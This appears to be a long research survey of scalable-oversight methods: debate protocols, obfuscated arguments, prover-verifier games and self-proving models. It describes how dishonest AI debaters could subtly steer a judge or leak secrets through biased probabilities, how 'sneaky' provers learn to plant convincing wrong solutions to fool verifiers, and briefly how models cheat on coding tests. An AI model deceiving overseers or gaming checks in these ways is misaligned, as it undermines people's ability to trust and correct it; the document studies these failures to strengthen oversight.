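Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, since a result that depends on a few fallible answers doesn't mean much. They suggest creating it by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well if errors are independent. If five lawyers each independently misjudge 10% of clauses, their majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. But if all five learned the same mistaken reading of liability clauses, they will agree on the wrong verdict every time, and adding more lawyers who learned that reading won't help.

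Spot checks don't catch this kind of error either, because they compare the prover's record with what the person says. In all of these theorems, "correct" means "what the oracle would answer", so a prover that knows lawyers misread liability clauses can record the mistaken verdicts and pass every check. The definition of robustness allows for errors in the worst places, but only up to the fraction ε. Bowkis and colleagues warned that training may raise the error rate by selecting for mistakes that reviewers miss. For example, a model rewarded for contracts that pass review could learn to put more of its bad terms into liability clauses. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate would solve this problem, because those forms have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that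 evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors of this sort.

People also differ from oracles in ways that redundancy doesn't fix. An oracle is a fixed function, so its answer to a question never depends on earlier questions. A lawyer reviewing the fortieth clause in an afternoon may be tired or influenced by the first 39. The verifier must also be able to describe the whole computation in advance, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which nobody knows how to do the task, which is a large part of what scalable oversight is meant to handle.

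They also leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly for their digits because they had all of the network's answers in a table. With human judges, we don't know how many wrong answers the task can tolerate or how many wrong answers people will give. A reader of Hilton and Irving's proposal asked how any experiment could establish the second number, since many of the questions that matter have no known right answer to check against.

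## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE assumes an honest debater who can search an exponentially long computation for a single error. No real system can do that, which is why obfuscated arguments work. Geoffrey Irving and others have designed two protocols for debaters with limited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate (2023), one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument, so the other, Bob, can find any error by checking each line. In prover-estimator debate (2025), Alice gives only part of the argument, and Bob estimates the probability of an error without having to locate it.

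### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal drafting as its example. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions, and a random spot check would probably miss one. The paper treats a lawyer as an oracle and the review of a draft as a computation of *T* steps, some of which are questions to the lawyer. The goal is for an honest debater to do little more work than the review itself takes, and for the number of questions the lawyer answers to stay fixed as *T* grows, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

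Their simplest protocol has three moves:

1. Alice writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of each answer the lawyer would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking the lawyer at most one question.

If Alice's record is correct, Bob cannot point to a wrong step, however powerful he is. If her conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by doing the review himself and comparing the two records. So for arguments written out in full, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie under this protocol, which is the first of the five predictions. The proof assumes that both debaters can predict the lawyer's answers perfectly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate their ability.

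This version relies on cross-examination, which here also lets the judge look up single entries in Alice's record. If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, the debaters can instead repeatedly split the computation in half using snapshots of its memory, as in the proof that DEBATE = PSPACE. The table lists the resources required, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of a question to the lawyer, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

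| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | at most 1 |
| Full record with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | at most 1 |
| Full record, when people's answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

During training, real lawyers answer only the judge's questions, and the debaters rely on their own predictions for the rest. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, but no lawyer takes part, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, a trained system could state its answer without a debate.

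### How little the judge has to read

A judge who checks only one step still has to read which step Bob means. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read. They use the same three moves to show that this number is at most log₂ *m* + 3 for a calculation of *m* logical operations.

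They also proved a lower limit on the number of bits a judge must read. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing where to look next after each one, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* places across all possible sequences of readings. If the answer depends on every one of *n* input bits, 2^*ℓ* must be greater than *n* for the judge to be able to reach them all. So a judge needs at least 20 bits to decide whether the number of switches turned on, out of a million, is odd. About 25 are enough, because a circuit of roughly three million logical operations can compute this. A judge who reads at random and accepts some risk of error could reduce the number of bits by only about three.

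Raising the lower limit even slightly would be a major result. A proof that a problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for that problem needs at least 8*n* logical operations. The best lower limit known for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

Debaters with ordinary computing power can make the same three moves if the calculation is short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the number of bits in harder cases or when the judge also has to ask people about their values.

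### When people's answers vary

Two lawyers may disagree about a clause, and one lawyer may answer differently on different days. The 2018 paper had left this kind of chance as an open problem, because Alice could pick convenient outcomes without making a false statement. The 2023 paper solves it by making the debaters choose the outcomes jointly:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes, say 75%.
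2. She asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer counts as yes. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so it does, and they go on to the next step.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts that question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.
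5. If Bob never stops her, her final answer stands.

The sum in step 2 is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control it alone. Alice can still misstate a probability, but Bob can challenge that as he would any false statement. For example, suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study because she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks people about that study.

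Misstatements too small to detect can still add up. *K* limits how far. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* times that amount:

$$\bigl|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\,\max_z\bigl|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

Here *M* is the computation on input *x*, 𝒪 stands for people's real answers, and 𝒪′ for slightly different ones. Suppose a lawyer must approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the whole contract's chance falls to 37%, so *K* is at least 630. *K*² is then about 400,000, and asking about all 1,000 clauses would take far less work. If the contract needs approval for only half the clauses and each has a 70% chance, *K* is about 5 however long the contract is. The protocol saves work only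 when *K* is well below the square root of *T*. This requirement resembles the robustness that single-prover protocols need.

The theorem shows that the human effort needn't grow with the task, but that effort may still be impractically large. With the constants in the 2023 paper, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning a single debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. That version has different constants, and a sharper analysis could presumably reduce them.

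### Steering the judge without losing

The judge has to allow for small errors in Alice's probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what Alice can do within that allowance. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can choose evidence that proves it is unsafe and also hints that its maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked her to settle. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but Alice has also influenced what the judge believes about the maintenance.

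In the mathematical version, Alice has one secret yes-or-no fact. She raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers them by Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is 150*K*, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's chance of answering yes. But the information the record reveals about her secret grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until a reader could work out the secret.

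With *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.04 percentage points, so leaking one yes-or-no fact takes on the order of six million steps. The leak matters mainly to people who read the whole record later, such as auditors, because the judge in the 2023 protocol needs only the final answer or the disputed step. But a debater arguing in ordinary language has much more freedom, since it can choose which true points to make and in what order, and the theorem doesn't measure that freedom.

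Rewarding Alice for accurate probabilities wouldn't reliably stop her, because she might value steering the judge more than the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob object when Alice's probabilities lean in one direction on average over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, so checking 100 steps together can detect a lean about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single step. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice with a detectable lean wins less than 1% of the time. The check makes more work for the judge and catches only a consistent lean, so Alice could presumably avoid it by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a pattern that a reader knows.

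### Arguments that someone has to find

Doubly-efficient debate also covers questions where Alice proposes her own solution. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, she could write a research plan, justify each part and carry it out, and Bob could challenge any step. But the theorems for this case assume that the honest debater already has the plan and its justification. Finding them may take far more than polynomial time, which the theorems don't count. The protocol therefore doesn't help an engineer who is sure from experience that a design will fail but hasn't found an argument others can check.

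The largest complexity class the protocol handles is MA with human judgement as an oracle, so it stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. Its contribution is that checking conclusions in that class takes much less human time.

The length of a full argument is a further obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts people can't check directly. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify in terms a person could follow, so the full argument has a million steps. If Alice could write out her own 1,000 steps and then justify only the one Bob challenges, 2,000 would be enough. The reduction could be larger for a rule of thumb learned in training, because its full justification might be as long as the training data.

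But this shortcut brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with answers that neither debater can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether some protocol could allow arguments too long to write out and still give the honest side an efficient strategy.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a partial answer. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, while Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities.

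1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. A trusted source of random numbers draws an answer to each subclaim using Bob's probabilities. These answers imply that the claim is true or false, and the payoff depends on how this compares with his earlier probability.
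5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In the original form of debate Bob had to choose which subclaim to challenge, and obfuscated arguments exploited exactly that. Here Alice has to choose. At a level *k* steps above the judge's decision, her payoff is

$$r^{k}\,a\,(v-p),$$

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The factor *r* is at most 1, so payoffs tend to be larger closer to the judge. Alice also gets a small payment at the start if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers. With *d* levels of splitting, this payment is *r*^(*d*+1). Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

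For example, suppose a program has two functions and works only if both do. Alice says whether the program works and splits the claim once, and the judge tests the function she picks. In this example, *r* = 1/2.

| The program | Alice's answer | Bob's probabilities | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Program 100%, each function 100% | 1/4 |
| Works | Works | Program 0%, each function 50% | 1/2 |
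| One function has a bug, and neither debater knows which | Works | Program 0%, each function 50% | 0 |
| One function has a bug, and neither debater knows which | Doesn't work | Program 0%, each function 50% | 1/4 |

In the second row, Bob is lying. He says that exactly one function works, which fits his claim that the program doesn't. But Alice knows that both work, so she can pick either, say that Bob's probability for it is "too low", and gain 1/2 when the judge tests it. In the third row, Alice is lying and Bob gives the same probabilities. She has to guess which function works, and she is as likely to lose 1/2 as to gain it. She does better by admitting that the program doesn't work, as in the last row, and collecting the initial payment.

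So Bob now only has to give probabilities that Alice can't improve on, instead of finding the bug. He is like a weather forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain. The forecast doesn't identify the rainy days, but nobody can profit by betting against it unless they can pick out days when it is too high or too low. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a large code change written as a single function. A reviewer may be confident that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and its author may not know either.

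The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. A limited number of adjustments is enough, so the final Bob needs only limited computation. But each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on hard questions, and finding such a Bob is left to training.

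### Stability

The same tactic works against an honest Alice whose argument is fragile. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for the main claim is then off by 100 percentage points, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 10. If Alice splits one of those subclaims into ten more, he can reduce his error on each new subclaim to one point.

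An argument's stability measures how much errors can grow in this way. An argument is *ρ*-stable if an error of at most *ε* in each subclaim's probability changes the main claim's probability by at most *ρε*. The table gives examples in which all the subclaims are true and Bob is one percentage point off on each. The protocol sets *r* to 1/*ρ*, so the initial payment is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). The last column gives this payment for a debate with ten levels.

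| What the main claim needs | Largest error in the main claim | *ρ* | Initial payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two subclaims | 1 point | 1 | 1 |
| At least two of three subclaims | 1.5 points | 1.5 | about 1/86 |
| Both of two subclaims | 2 points | 2 | 1/2,048 |
| All ten of ten subclaims | 10 points | 10 | 1/100 billion |

Suppose Bob gives each of two subclaims a 1% chance of being false. If the main claim needs both, its chance of being false can be as high as 2%, when the subclaims are never false together. If either subclaim is enough, the main claim is false only when both are, which has at most a 1% chance.

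The theorem has two halves. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is *ρ*-stable, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. And against any Alice, honest or not, some Bob can hold her average payoff below

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. An Alice who lies about a tenth of the questions therefore gives up about a tenth of what she could have earned. The second half doesn't require a stable argument. If Alice can't find one, training will fail to reward some true answers, but it won't make lying profitable. Developers could also see the failure, because her average payoff would stay below the known level.

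Bob's side of the bargain is expensive. With *q* subclaims per level and a question of length *n*, the limit on the size of his strategy is on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^{2}}{\eta^{2}}.$$

The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time. The margin *η* must also be smaller than the payoff at stake. In a ten-level debate with *ρ* = 2, catching an Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions requires 1/*η*² to be more than 400 million. These factors give an upper limit on Bob's effort, and a real Bob might need much less. The paper describes his effort as comparable to Alice's, meaning that for a fixed number of subclaims it grows only moderately with the length of the question.

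When every step of an argument is necessary, *ρ* equals the number of subclaims, and developers would need about as many debates to get a useful training signal as if Bob challenged subclaims at random. The original 2025 version of the paper excluded such arguments because it required errors in subclaims to shrink as they carried up to the main claim. The July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem, allows *ρ* to be larger than 1 and states how this affects the number of debates needed. For mathematical proofs, where every step usually matters, the paper suggests having a computer check them in Lean and using debate for the less formal claims.

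Alice can sometimes make an argument stable by giving several pieces of evidence for each claim and letting the majority decide. This works only if the errors are independent, and the protocol doesn't check that they are. If developers rely on this method when the errors aren't independent, they lose the guarantee against lying as well as the one for honest answers.

Bob also can no longer make counterarguments. In the 2018 holiday debate, Alice could object that the judge's passport wouldn't arrive in time for Bali. An estimator who knows about the passport can only give a low probability to "the trip is possible", even if one sentence would have settled the matter. The paper lists this as a limitation, with the hope that future protocols will restore counterarguments.

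The debaters also need similar abilities. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol is for two copies of the same model, or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that people's judgements can be inconsistent. Alice could then choose subclaims that force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself, and benefit either way. Irving agreed that systematic human error was "a big issue" and said it might break the argument for safety before training began.

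### Barnes's criticism

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed it was going to change, but it has stayed the same. Irving replied to her comment, "I agree with this!"

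Jacob Pfau, who was not an author of the paper, asked why it shouldn't change people's minds, since it shows that a dishonest debater can't gain from obfuscation. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many honest ones too. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

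Her description of the problem seems right, but the protocol is still an advance. Training under the earlier rules could reward lies that nobody could locate, whereas training under the new ones gives honest but fragile arguments too little reward, which is a safer failure. How serious this failure is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody knows that. Barnes gave a likely counterexample, proposed by Christiano, in which a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may have no compact argument for its choice of words.

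Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist by having two debaters argue about whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to appeal to what mathematicians find natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

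### A first attempt at training

The theorem describes an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response. The paper recommends approximating this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou did so in their training experiment, using two copies of their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test.

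Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with the estimator updated in every round and the prover in every fifth. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge by voting on whether claims were true. The estimator learned to match these verdicts. This differs slightly from the payoff in the theorem, where the estimator gains only what the prover loses. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

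By a standard measure, the prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's errors fluctuated without clearly shrinking. In a sample debate from a version with three billion parameters, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds and did no better.

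Guan and Hou say the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or make the debate uninformative. Their measurements fit uninformative debate better than exploitation, because a prover that was exploiting the estimator should have earned more reward as training went on, and this prover's reward barely changed. They also conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they list model size and computing power among the study's limitations.

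Guan and Hou acknowledge that their experiment can't refute the theorem. The guarantee for honest provers applies only if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and split claims in a stable way, and these provers often couldn't produce subclaims related to the question. The result still counts against the idea that the right payoffs alone will teach small models to debate. This bears on the fourth of the five predictions, that self-play training finds the honest equilibrium. It is still unknown whether much larger models would do better. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge's verdicts more reliable and training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both models together and testing them on arguments with hidden flaws.

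## Prover-verifier games and trained critics

Debate takes the judge's abilities and biases as given. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier is a neural network that learns to check answers while another network, the prover, learns to convince it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends one message, and the verifier outputs a probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for convincing the verifier that the answer is yes, regardless of the true answer. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

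Training does not specify what a proof should look like. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. If the image had no such plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier checked that patch and output "no".

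### Why the verifier has to commit first

The outcome of the game depends on which player commits to a strategy first and on whether the players see the question before or after committing. Anil and colleagues analysed eight combinations. An equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol in only two of them, and in both the verifier commits first, before it sees the question.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send noise. The prover's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier assigns to yes. Suppose half the answers are yes and the verifier can't tell which by itself. If the messages are noise, the verifier assigns yes a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to assign 90% half the time and 10% the other half, the prover's average loss rises to about 1.20. Anil and colleagues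 named this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of burying the truth in rubbish.

A verifier that commits to a rule first can reject everything that fails its check, so the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. A verifier with a bad rule could do better by switching to a sound one, so a bad rule can't be part of an equilibrium. This result assumes that the verifier can carry out some perfect rule. Game theorists call this kind of solution, in which one player commits and the other responds, a Stackelberg equilibrium.

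When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is still a Nash equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for the prover to send noise and the verifier to ignore it, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone. By contrast, Irving and colleagues had expected both debaters to be honest in every Nash equilibrium of debate, which is a more complex game.

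Training a verifier to account for how the prover will respond takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation. They then tested the verifier by freezing it and either training the prover further or optimising the messages directly. This test matters because a verifier can look accurate during training by relying on an irrelevant pattern in the prover's messages that reveals when a claim is false. On the plus task, the frozen verifier's precision stayed at 0.99 or higher. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

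### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted solutions to school mathematics problems to be legible, meaning that a weaker checker can easily tell whether they are correct. When they rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for correct final answers, it became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

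Their alternative repeats the following steps:

1. Train a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The training data are solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train a much larger model as the prover. A prompt gives it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
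3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the method needs problems whose answers are already available, at least for training.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. Its early solutions were often nonsense, while many later ones were mostly sound with a single mistake. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it arrives at four gallons and $100 per flatmate instead of three gallons and $75.

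Here too, a verifier could at first have scored well without checking any arithmetic. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, probably by their style. By the last round, it did little better than chance. With another version of the reward, the two styles stayed easy to separate, and the sneaky prover's task did not consistently get harder from one round to the next.

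Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, again with a limit of 45 seconds. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. This is good evidence that some of the legibility carries over to people, at least for easy problems in a standard format.

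The evidence that people find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge is much weaker, although the paper's abstract gives both findings equal prominence. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed".

The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that OpenAI's researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. This large loss counts against the last of the five predictions from 2018, that safer training would reduce capability only a little, though that prediction was about debate.

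### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues found that the method worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small. They measured size by the amount of computation used in pretraining.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover improved |
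| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier became no harder to fool |

Within the middle range, larger verifiers were more robust. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack fooled a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kept fooling a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size for several more rounds.

Theory did not predict this pattern. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to perfect checking, but their theorem lets the prover use any strategy and does not include the relative size of prover and verifier. Complexity theory does suggest the failure with small verifiers, since a verifier that can't carry out a check gains nothing from a proof. It gives no reason to expect the failure with large ones, because a stronger verifier can always run a weaker one's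 program and so, in theory, do at least as well.

The theory leaves out how the players learn. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. Another, simpler reason for the poor legibility is probably that a verifier as capable as the prover can follow solutions that people can't, so the prover can convince it without writing clearly. A better judge therefore isn't always better for training a prover to write legibly, which complicates the prediction that judge quality stops mattering above some threshold.

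This pattern comes from one dataset and one family of models, and the researchers tuned the mix of training data only for verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size. They say poor settings may explain the failures at both extremes. They also tried a version without roles, in which the prover earned reward for being convincing. In that version, even verifiers as large as the prover generally became harder to fool, though mid-sized ones improved more. But in the same flawed pilot, people's ability to judge the solutions did not improve significantly.

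### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could work out the answer without having to make its working legible, and another could turn that working into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone and froze it. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which had the correct answer, learned to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

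Kim and Lee used small models: Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They measured accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the design almost guarantees the accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is the claim that needs testing. They report only that the translations became shorter and better structured. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low score.

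When the solver is wrong, a translator must keep the wrong answer without making it convincing. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the reward when the known answer showed that the solver was wrong, so the translator lost points if its explanation was more persuasive than average. New problems have no answer key, so the translator must have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even a good translation shows only that the answer can be justified, not how the solver reached it.

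### Guarantees for every question and guarantees on average

The theorem about committing first is also less general than it first appeared. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed that it depends on restrictions on the players' strategies, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for a given question. Without those restrictions, the original game may have equilibria that are not valid proof systems, and some valid proof systems may not be equilibria.

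They repaired the game by changing what the verifier minimises. The original verifier minimises its average loss. If it always accepts one particular faulty program out of a thousand, its average accuracy can still be 99.9%, but a proof system has to work for that program too. In the new game, the verifier minimises the sum of its two worst error rates:

$$\max_{x\ \text{true}}\Pr[\text{reject }x]\;+\;\max_{x\ \text{false}}\Pr[\text{accept }x].$$

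The prover wants the first term to be small and the second to be large. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, whenever a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. They also extended the original game, which has one message and corresponds to NP. Several rounds with one prover correspond to PSPACE, and several rounds with two isolated provers correspond to NEXP.

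The main experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The one-prover and two-prover games with several rounds both raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Adding the second prover, which in theory extends the game's reach from PSPACE to NEXP, thus made little difference to average accuracy, although the two-prover version had the fewest programs on which the verifier failed every time.

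Part of that 11% probably came from the training procedure. The verifier trained alone had drifted towards rejecting too many programs, and when Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, its average accuracy rose considerably. The experiments also did not use the algorithms the theory calls for. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that it involves training a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one.

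*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids these difficulties by training only the model. The verifier is a program that a person writes and proves sound. Before anyone relies on an answer, the program queries the model and accepts or rejects the answer. Soundness holds for every question and against any prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and access to the program's code. The model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average, over the kind of questions it was trained on.

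If a model proves its answer with probability at least *β* on a typical question, and the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most *s*, then

$$\Pr[\text{the model's answer is correct}]\ge\beta-s.$$

With *β* = 95% and *s* = 1%, at least 94% of answers are correct. More usefully, someone who needs one particular answer can run the check on it. If the answer is wrong, the program rejects it at least 99% of the time, and the person can then ask again or find a better model.

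| Work | Verifier | What the theory guarantees | What it leaves to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Learned | A verifier-first equilibrium is a perfect protocol, under restrictions on strategies | Finding the equilibrium |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learned | An approximate verifier-first equilibrium has limited error on every question | Finding the equilibrium and controlling the worst case |
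| Amit and colleagues | Written by hand | The verifier almost always rejects wrong answers, on every question | Teaching the model to prove its correct answers |

The strongest guarantee therefore covers the narrowest set of tasks, because someone must define a correct answer precisely enough to write the verifier. Nobody can do that for a question like "Should we interview Eve?" A learned verifier can attempt such tasks if it has labelled examples, but its soundness depends on how well training went. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also notes that researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models, whereas self-proving models have a verifier check each answer when the model is in use.

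Hand-written verifiers also seem to be where these ideas have come closest to routine practice. Amit and colleagues proposed training a model on the verifier's decisions. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their method. The training loop is similar, but the guarantee carries over only if the program that gives the reward is sound. Software tests usually aren't sound, because faulty code can pass them, and models that cheat on coding tests exploit this.

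### Flaws a model can detect but not state

A low score from a verifier is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. A critic writes out the objection, so a person only has to decide whether it is valid. An answer and its critique form a two-statement debate, which corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Saunders and colleagues argued that developers could reach the third level by training a model to criticise critiques and having people judge its criticisms.

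"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" had models write short summaries of some aspect of a text and then criticise them. People listed the flaws they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to draw on. Human writers had written some of the summaries to mislead, and had tried to make the flaw in each one hard to spot.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
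|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of seven | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Objections that the misleading summary's author accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

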